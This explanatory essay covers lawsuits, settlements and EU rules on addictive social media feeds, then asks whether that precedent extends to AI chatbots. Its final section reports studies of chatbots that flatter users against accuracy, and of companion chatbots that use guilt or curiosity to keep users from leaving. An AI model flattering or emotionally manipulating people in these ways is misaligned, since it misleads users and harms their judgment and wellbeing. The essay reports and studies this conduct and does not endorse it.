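In the recent cases, plaintiffs sued over the product's design instead. They argue that it was negligent to build a feed that never ends and videos that start by themselves, because the companies could foresee that children would use them compulsively. These features work the same way whatever the posts are about. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies failed to warn users of the risks, which they could have done without removing any posts.

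Legal scholars disagree about whether a platform's design can be separated from its content. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska compares the platforms to book printers, since courts already distinguish how a book is printed from what it contains. He thinks the comparison is too kind to the platforms, and likens a feed to a slot machine that buzzes in the player's pocket and starts the next spin unless she opts out. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University calls the distinction between design and content "illusory." He warns that plaintiffs will always say their complaint is about design, which would leave Section 230 with almost no effect.

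Goldman has a point, because people scroll through a feed to see the posts, so the harm always depends partly on content. But some features are easier to separate from content than others. Autoplay controls when the next video starts, while a ranking algorithm selects which video it is, which is much closer to what an editor does. If higher courts accept the distinction between design and content at all, autoplay and infinite scroll will probably be easier to sue over than ranking.

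### The Los Angeles verdict

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury delivered the first verdict in the many lawsuits over addictive social media design. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she became addicted and that the addiction worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on infinite scroll, autoplay and the systems that kept serving her more content. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before trial, according to EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

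The jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent in designing the apps and had failed to warn users of the risks. The vote was ten to two, according to Dagens PS's *EU vill minska mobilberoendet*. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent and Google 30 percent.

Meta's share of the verdict is $4.2 million, about 11 minutes of revenue for a company that took in $201 billion in 2025. The number of similar cases is a bigger threat. Scientific American counted about 1,600 in California, plus more than 10,000 individual cases and some 800 claims by school districts nationwide. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it came in a bellwether case, a trial that helps both sides judge what the remaining claims are worth. If 10,000 people each won $6 million, the companies would owe $60 billion,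 though most plaintiffs are unlikely to win close to that much.

Meta responded that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Goldman adds that K.G.M. had earlier trauma, which makes it harder to say what Instagram and YouTube did to her. But the jury found that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, which did not require the apps to be the only cause. An app can still make things worse for a teenager who has other troubles.

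The verdict provides little evidence about the typical user, because the jurors were judging one woman's life and couldn't compare it with the life she would have had without the apps. It is also consistent with the small average effects on well-being in the experiments that paid adults to cut back.

In June, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would appeal too. Dickinson expects the appeal to be decided on Section 230 and free speech, because higher courts usually defer to juries on the facts. The verdict requires the companies to pay damages but not to change anything users see on Instagram or YouTube.

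The day before, a New Mexico jury had reached a verdict against Meta that led to a much larger penalty, $375 million. That case was less about feeds, though news reports often mention the two together. According to Scientific American, the jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and had enabled child sexual exploitation. The Los Angeles Times reported that the verdict also covered harm to children's mental health. The verdict is a weak precedent against feed design, because a company could end infinite scroll and still let strangers contact children. Meta said it would appeal.

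### Meta settles with the states

A third case produced changes. In October 2023, a large group of states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed features that drive compulsive use, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data on children under 13. Meta tried repeatedly to stop the case, but a court dismissed its Section 230 appeal in August 2026, according to the California Attorney General (2026), and the trial began on August 18.

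Witnesses had to answer under oath for Meta's internal research on teenagers, some of it public since 2021. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted on August 25 that he had promoted safety tools, including Take a Break, without disclosing how few teenagers used them in early tests, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *Meta settlement puts social media industry on notice* (2026). Meta signed a settlement the same day, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved it on August 26, within hours of the filing, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denies the allegations, and because it settled, the court won't decide whether its design broke the law.

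These are the main changes for users under 18, as listed in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

| Change | On by default? |
|---|---|
| Limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined | Yes, and only a parent can lift it |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Yes, and only a parent can lift it |
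| Most notifications blocked from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | Yes |
| Like counts hidden | Yes |
| Prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Yes |
| Feed without personalized recommendations | No, a teenager or parent has to choose it |
| Autoplay turned off | No, a teenager or parent has to choose it |

Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. Neither list mentions an end to infinite scroll.

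The settlement therefore limits how long teenagers can use the apps, but mostly leaves in place the features that make the apps hard to put down. Until they reach the two-hour limit, teenagers get the same personalized feed and autoplay as before unless they or a parent have changed the settings. Experience with Take a Break suggests that few teenagers will change them.

The time limit is still much stronger than TikTok's 60-minute prompt. It probably won't affect most teenagers, because internal figures from Instagram and TikTok together suggest an average of less than an hour a day on Instagram. But someone who spends four hours a day on Meta's apps would lose two hours, and heavy users are the most likely to have problems.

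She might then spend the two hours on TikTok. Meta says that teenagers who are restricted on one app "simply move to another." The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but Indians did spend far more time on Instagram after their government banned TikTok.

Meta used this argument to put pressure on its rivals. Participating states will get about $12.7 billion over ten years, plus another $5.3 billion from Meta only if YouTube and TikTok each pay a matching amount and adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks. If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit drops to one hour and its night block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) describes a separate agreement with Texas, which is apparently why Meta's total of $18 billion is higher than the states' $17 billion.

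These conditions give the states a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to pursue Meta's competitors, but the competitors remain unpersuaded. In September, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, declined to join the settlement, saying that YouTube was a very different platform with its own protections, according to Yeni Şafak's *YouTube CEO rejects Meta's multistate child safety settlement*. California and New York are already leading a separate lawsuit against TikTok.

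The money alone is unlikely to change Meta's business. Meta will pay the $17 billion over a decade, and the total is close to its profit for a single quarter. Its shares rose 1 percent on the day of the announcement. In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), Katharina Kopp argues that Meta will keep selling young people's attention to advertisers, so it will still want to hold it. Two months after the settlement, nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for stronger protections, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

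The settlement is a big improvement on Meta's earlier promises because it can be enforced. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies and can report concerns to the states, which can ask a judge to hold the company in contempt. The outside researchers who tested Teen Accounts in 2025 had no power to make Meta fix what they found.

The settlement took effect on August 27, and most of its terms last ten years. It does not affect adults' feeds. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, expected Meta to make the changes "over the coming months." It is unclear how many of the changes teenagers can see so far.

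### California's law and free speech

California has also passed a law that restricts feeds more than the settlement does. Assembly Bill 1709, signed on September 10, would let users under 16 keep their accounts but stop platforms from giving them autoplay or an "addictive feed" from January 1, 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*, an addictive feed is one that selects or prioritizes users' posts based on information about the user or their device.

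Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate lawsuits challenging the law on November 4. They argue that it violates Section 230 and the First Amendment because it interferes with how they select and display lawful content. They also say it overrides parents' choices. No court had ruled on the suits as of November 6, so the law had not changed anything for users.

Supporters reply that the law regulates features, not opinions. Lennon Torres of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, says the companies are defending "a business model that profits from keeping kids scrolling." But profiting this way doesn't show that the law is constitutional, since newspapers also make money by holding readers' attention.

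The free-speech objection seems weaker for autoplay, because a child can still watch any video she chooses. YouTube says it already turns autoplay off by default for users under 18, so the main change on YouTube would be that users under 16 couldn't turn it back on. The ban on personalized feeds is harder to defend, because it restricts which posts a company may recommend and to whom.

Google also argues that personalized recommendations help young people find videos suitable for their age. This is plausible because the chronological feeds in the 2020 election experiment contained more content from untrustworthy sources.

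In August, Meta agreed in a settlement to give teenagers the option of a feed without personalized recommendations. In November, it sued over a law that would make this the only feed available to under-16s. Meta probably expects few teenagers to choose the feed when it is optional.

A settlement also avoids much of the constitutional dispute, because the company agrees to the changes. Vincent Joralemon, a legal expert at Berkeley, told AFP that suing companies until they change their own platforms is a "clever workaround" for the First Amendment. But this approach works on one company at a time, and only when that company would rather settle than finish the trial.

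### Europe's findings and the off switch

The European Commission can fine a platform without persuading a jury that it harmed a particular person. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll after a certain time, change its recommendations, and introduce effective breaks, including at night.

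Next, in July, the Commission made preliminary findings about infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides. It doesn't oblige the company to change anything, so neither set of findings has altered a feed by itself.

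On November 11, the Commission proposed a separate law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would cover far more companies. It would apply to streaming services, games and shopping sites as well as social media. Adults would get the right to switch off certain features, set out in Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026):

- autoplay and other "uninterrupted consumption" without regular breaks, which would include infinite scroll
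- notifications that have nothing to do with the user's own activity
- rewards for using a service more often or at set times, such as streaks
- features that simulate a personal relationship, such as a chatbot's

Services would not be allowed to offer these features to minors. A separate proposal, the Kids Act, would set the rules for minors on social media, video platforms and companion chatbots, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea propuso que los usuarios puedan apagar el desplazamiento infinito* (2026).

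The Digital Fairness Act would also ban the sale of loot boxes to minors. Adults could turn loot boxes off, and companies would have to publish the odds. Unlike the lawyers in Los Angeles, regulators wouldn't have to prove that a feature had affected anyone. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that breaking the design rules would itself be an unfair practice. In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta.

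The list of features that adults could switch off doesn't include ranking. Europeans can already choose a feed that isn't based on profiling, because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer one. But someone who switched off every feature on the list without also changing her feed would still see the posts the company expected to engage her most.

The phrase about regular breaks could also create a loophole. Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook engineer who testified against Meta, told Scientific American that Instagram once showed users a message saying they were all caught up. The company later put suggested posts underneath it, so people could keep scrolling. If a message like that counts as a break, a platform might satisfy the rule without giving people much reason to stop.

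Removing the features completely seems to reduce use. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Purpose Mode, a browser extension that removes infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations from social media sites. In a small study, participants spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on the sites, and some preferred them without these features. But the law would help only people who found and used the switch.

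In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, makes the main criticism of the proposal, that a switch hidden in the settings leaves all the responsibility with users, although the apps are built to undermine their self-control. Her Socialists and Democrats group wants the features off by default.

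The default setting could matter more than whether users have a switch. Suppose autoplay adds 20 minutes a day to everyone's viewing. If it is on by default and 2% of users turn it off, average viewing falls by 24 seconds a day. If it is off by default and half of users turn it on, average viewing falls by ten minutes a day. Half is a realistic share, since about half of the people who gave up autoplay in the Netflix experiment planned to turn it back on.

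Turning these features off by default would leave adults just as free to use them. The Commission could object that many adults like the features and should be free to keep them, and its consumer commissioner, Michael McGrath, describes the aim as "more choice and control for consumers." But adults could still turn the features on. Platforms could instead ask each user to choose when she opens an account, which greatly raised the use of deposit limits in the Åland Islands trial.

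The Commission estimates the benefits to consumers, including the value of time saved, at €13.7 billion a year. It expects the rules to cost companies €678 million a year, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea quiere que los usuarios puedan apagar la reproducción automática* (2026). How much time people save depends heavily on how many of them use the switches.

The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law, and Germany would rather amend the existing rules. The leaked draft gave companies 12 months to comply after the law enters into force. Users therefore won't see the new switches soon unless companies introduce them early.

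### Age limits instead of design rules

Some governments want to keep children off social media instead of changing what they see there. Since December 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. The European Union plans to bar children under 13, according to HeadTopics' *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to ban dark patterns*.

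An age limit avoids arguments about which features are addictive. It also gives a teenager less reason to stay on an app for her friends, provided that most of them leave too. But it doesn't change the feed. An effective age limit of 13 would have kept K.G.M. off Instagram for another four years, after which she would have had the same infinite scroll. Under California's rule for under-16s, she could have joined at 13 with a plainer feed.

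A child who loses her account under an age limit may also lose contact with friends and support groups, while a design rule lets her keep that contact. She may also keep using the platform despite the limit. Meta already bans children under 13, but some join with a false birth date. In Australia, a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in. The number of accounts that platforms close is therefore a poor measure of an age limit's success. Researchers would need to know how much time the children spend on screens afterward and what they spend it on.

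Any rule that treats children differently requires companies to know who is a child. Checking everyone's age means collecting personal data from adults too, and the checks are sometimes wrong. National Law Review points out that the Digital Fairness Act would neither require age checks nor provide the means to carry them out, and that it is not meant to lead companies to collect more personal data. Yet a company could be treated as knowing that it has young users because of, for example, a game's age rating.

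Meta wants app stores to verify ages and pass the information to apps, which would spare each app from doing its own checks and shift the work and some of the blame to Apple and Google. A company could avoid most age checks by turning autoplay and infinite scroll off by default for everyone, then verifying that people are adults only when they ask to turn the features on.

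## How far the precedent carries to AI that pleases its users

The European proposal for a switch to turn off autoplay would also cover chatbots that simulate a relationship to keep people talking, treating them like other engagement-maximizing products. The comparison holds only if training a chatbot on users' ratings, or tuning it to bring them back, makes it please people in ways they reward without noticing, and if this leaves them worse off. Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

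### From ratings to flattery

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have written. Many then train it on human judgments, in roughly three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model to predict such choices, so that it can score any answer.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

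Boursorama's *Pourquoi l'IA vous dit toujours que vous avez une excellente idée* treats flattery mainly as a by-product of this method, not as a plan to win customers. Even a slight preference for flattery is enough to produce it. Suppose people choose the flattering answer 55 times in 100 when two answers are otherwise equally good. The scoring model will rate the flattering answer slightly higher every time, and a chatbot trained hard enough on those scores will flatter in nearly every answer, rather than in 55 percent of them.

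Slot machine makers deliberately put extra near misses on their virtual reels, but a developer can produce a flattering chatbot while trying only to make a helpful one. Similarly, a well-meaning feed operator can mistake longer sessions for happier users.

### Higher ratings for taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. Among answers that took a clear side, human advisers endorsed the person's actions 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was apparently 47 percentage points higher. The models also judged 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had found the poster to be in the wrong, and they sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. One poster had hung trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. Reddit's top answer was that visitors should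 take their trash home, but OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park, according to The Decoder.

In an experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Compared with the other group, people who got the sycophantic version:

- rated themselves 25 percent more in the right
- were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship
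- rated the answers 9 percent higher in quality
- were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the AI again for similar questions

They also trusted it more. Both groups called their AI objective or fair about equally often, so many people apparently didn't notice the flattery.

But the researchers had told the other version to treat the user's behavior as unjustified, so some of the preference for the sycophantic AI may have been dislike of being scolded. The experiment shows that the AI changed people's opinions of themselves, but it can't show that those opinions became less accurate, because nobody knew who was at fault in these private conflicts. A second experiment, with 804 people, is stronger on that point because it used disputes that Reddit users had already judged. A sycophantic answer moved readers away from the Reddit verdict. The version that *Science* published in March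 2026 added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants. Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern.

A fairer comparison uses a neutral AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabeled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

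In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who discussed personal matters with the sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but users would be unlikely to blame a chatbot for this kind of slow harm.

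### Little demand for more

The main evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions about matters such as investing, forecasting and sharing money, then let some of them consult a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they consulted it than if they got no advice. Even one-sided advice seems to have contained enough information to change minds. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent had expected the opposite.

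Participants found an even more sycophantic version less useful and enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening questions to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) had a similar result. Users were less satisfied with a deliberately objective AI than with an ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41), but they didn't rate the ordinary one differently from two more sycophantic versions. Conversations were about equally long with all four, so flattery seems to have affected approval but not use.

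These findings fit together if approval rises with agreement up to about the level of today's chatbots and then flattens or falls. If so, competition gives companies no reason to make chatbots much more flattering or any less so. The kind of question probably matters too, because someone deciding how to invest wants the right answer, while a user describing a fight with a sister may mostly want to hear that she was unfair.

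### Emotional appeals at the goodbye

AI companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of these apps. In 200 short conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to stay. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental wellness app, never did this.

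The audit can't show whether the companies intended these replies. A chatbot trained on romantic fiction might produce clingy goodbyes without being designed to, though a company that reads its logs would soon notice them.

In an experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. After a plain reply, they stayed 16 more seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity helped explain the difference, but enjoyment did not. The added time was short, and the study covered only one goodbye per person, so it can't show what such replies do over months.

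De Freitas and colleagues then asked another 1,137 people how likely they would be to quit an app after seeing each reply, on a 100-point scale:

| Reply to the goodbye | Intention to quit |
|---|---|
| Plain acknowledgment | 45.6 |
| "One more thing" | 43.0 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 47.9 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 70.0 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 73.8 |

If a company dropped the replies that drove customers away, it would lose the arm-grabbing but keep the most effective hook. People rated that hook as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but it didn't make them want to leave. In this case the market would correct the crude version of the design and leave the more effective one in place.

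### Loneliness and dependence

Longer-term harm is harder to establish. In a trial by MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report that people who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialized less, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But participants chose how far to exceed the five minutes, so growing loneliness may have led to heavier use. On average, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

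The researchers did assign the style of chatbot at random. People given an expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, yet they were less emotionally dependent on it than text users who spent the same time. The advantage faded with longer use. Comparing people at equal use also leaves out any harm the voice did by making them talk longer. Still, a more engaging design didn't automatically produce more dependence.

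Older studies also give mixed results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that, over a week, people felt less lonely after each day's session, though loneliness also fell in the control group. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active companion users, found no direct link between session length and loneliness. Chatbots may truly comfort some lonely people, while slot machines seem less likely to.

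### What chatbots share with feeds, and what they don't

Chatbots share four features with social media and gambling that make correction harder. Satisfied users have no reason to leave or complain. Any harm tends to appear late. The company has a metric that rises when users are pleased, and can easily treat it as proof of quality. Rivals also compete for the same users, which favors whatever people like when they are choosing a product.

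The differences are more encouraging, though most of them help less than they first appear to.

A feed earns money from each extra minute of use, while a chatbot with a flat subscription fee may lose money on it. If a conversation costs the company 5 cents in computing, a subscriber who has 200 extra conversations a month costs it $10 and pays nothing more. This weakens the company's motive to prolong use, but not its motive to make the chatbot likable, because people renew subscriptions to things they like. The EUobserver opinion piece *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* argues that advertising would restore the motive to prolong use. But advertising doesn't fully explain clingy goodbyes. Chai showed ads and had the lowest rate of such goodbyes among the five apps, while Replika showed no ads and had a rate of 31 percent.

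A person can switch chatbots without persuading her friends to move, so she is much less tied to one product than students who stay on TikTok because their friends use it. That makes it easier to leave a chatbot that flatters too much, but equally easy to leave one that disagrees too often. TikTok's success showed that customers who are free to leave may choose the more absorbing product. Users of companion chatbots may also find it harder to leave because they are attached to them. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay, some users reacted with something like grief.

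Business customers push AI developers toward accuracy because they can measure errors and take their business elsewhere. A law firm that uses a chatbot to check contracts, for example, loses money if the chatbot approves a bad clause. No similar pressure restrained slot machines. But Cheng and colleagues made the same model flattering or critical by changing only its instructions, so a developer can sell an accurate version to firms while still selling other customers one that agrees with them.

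TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that after users complained in 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o "overly flattering or agreeable," and that the company says it has since fixed this. No slot machine manufacturer is known to have responded to criticism that way. However, quick fixes help only with faults that people can see. TechRadar found ChatGPT users still divided in 2026, with some saying that the flattery had become harder to detect. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes research in which scientists adjusted compliments and unwarranted agreement separately inside language models. A company could therefore remove the compliments that annoy users while its model still misleads them by agreeing when it shouldn't.

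Researchers had to recruit volunteers or wait for a leak to learn what Facebook's ranking did. With a chatbot, anyone can send the same questions to dozens of models and publish the results. One such test, Psychosis-Bench, puts models through 16 simulated conversations with a user who expresses delusions, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort*. The ease of outside testing is probably the most useful difference, because it makes hidden faults visible to buyers and regulators. Such testing works less well for products that remember their users, since a model may respond differently to a stranger's test question than to a message from someone it has been talking to for a year.

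### Whether competition will punish flattery

Cheng and colleagues expect competition to reward flattery. They think developers have little reason to curb it, because it encourages people to adopt a chatbot and return to it, and that training on users' ratings then makes the next model flatter more. Conlon and Schwardmann are more hopeful, because a company that increased flattery beyond today's level would probably please its users less.

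Both could be right about different uses. Competition should reduce flattery where users can check the answer, but have no effect on it or reward it in personal advice, where they mostly can't. A programmer who is told her faulty code is fine finds out when it crashes and may try another chatbot, but a man who is told he was right to stop speaking to his brother may never find out otherwise.

In marketing research by Chan and Sengupta, cited by Boursorama, a salesperson's compliment still influenced shoppers who saw through it and consciously discounted it. This is a reason to doubt Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that people might like flattery less if they could see it.

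People's wishes also depend on when researchers ask. In one of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, people said that understanding and validation mattered much more to them from a friend or relative than from an AI. Yet in the later study, most people who had just tried three chatbots wanted to continue with the one that validated them. These were different groups, and wanting validation less from an AI doesn't mean objecting to it. Still, the contrast resembles the gap between how people plan to use their phones and how they do. A better test would have people choose a chatbot's style a week in advance, then record whether they changed it during an argument with their partner.

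### Rules on simulated relationships

The American rules deal mainly with disclosure. Maine requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled. California has a similar requirement, with stricter rules for minors, according to Frei and Sarzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*. They point out that these duties may not apply when a companion is obviously artificial. Disclosure also addresses a different problem from sycophancy, since the people in the sycophancy experiments knew they were talking to an AI and it still changed their minds.

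The European proposals address design more directly. According to Key4biz's *Compagni AI*, the switch for adults in Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would apply to behavior such as repeated invitations to keep talking, whether from general-purpose or companion chatbots. For minors, the proposed Kids Act would require companies to avoid features that simulate relationships and create emotional dependence. Chatbots for minors also couldn't draw on earlier conversations by default, and companies would have to assess their products before release.

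Key4biz also objects that a switch leaves the responsibility with users, and calls for simulated intimacy to be off by default. The switch would also be the only protection for a child who passes as an adult.

The "one more thing" reply would probably fall under Article 17, because it invites a user who is leaving to stay. Ordinary sycophancy probably wouldn't, because a chatbot that tells someone he was right about his brother isn't necessarily simulating a relationship or prolonging the conversation. The switch might therefore do nothing about sycophancy, which is the better-documented problem. The rule would at least be easy to check. A regulator could say goodbye to an app 200 times with the switch on and 200 times with it off, then count the replies that encourage the user to stay.
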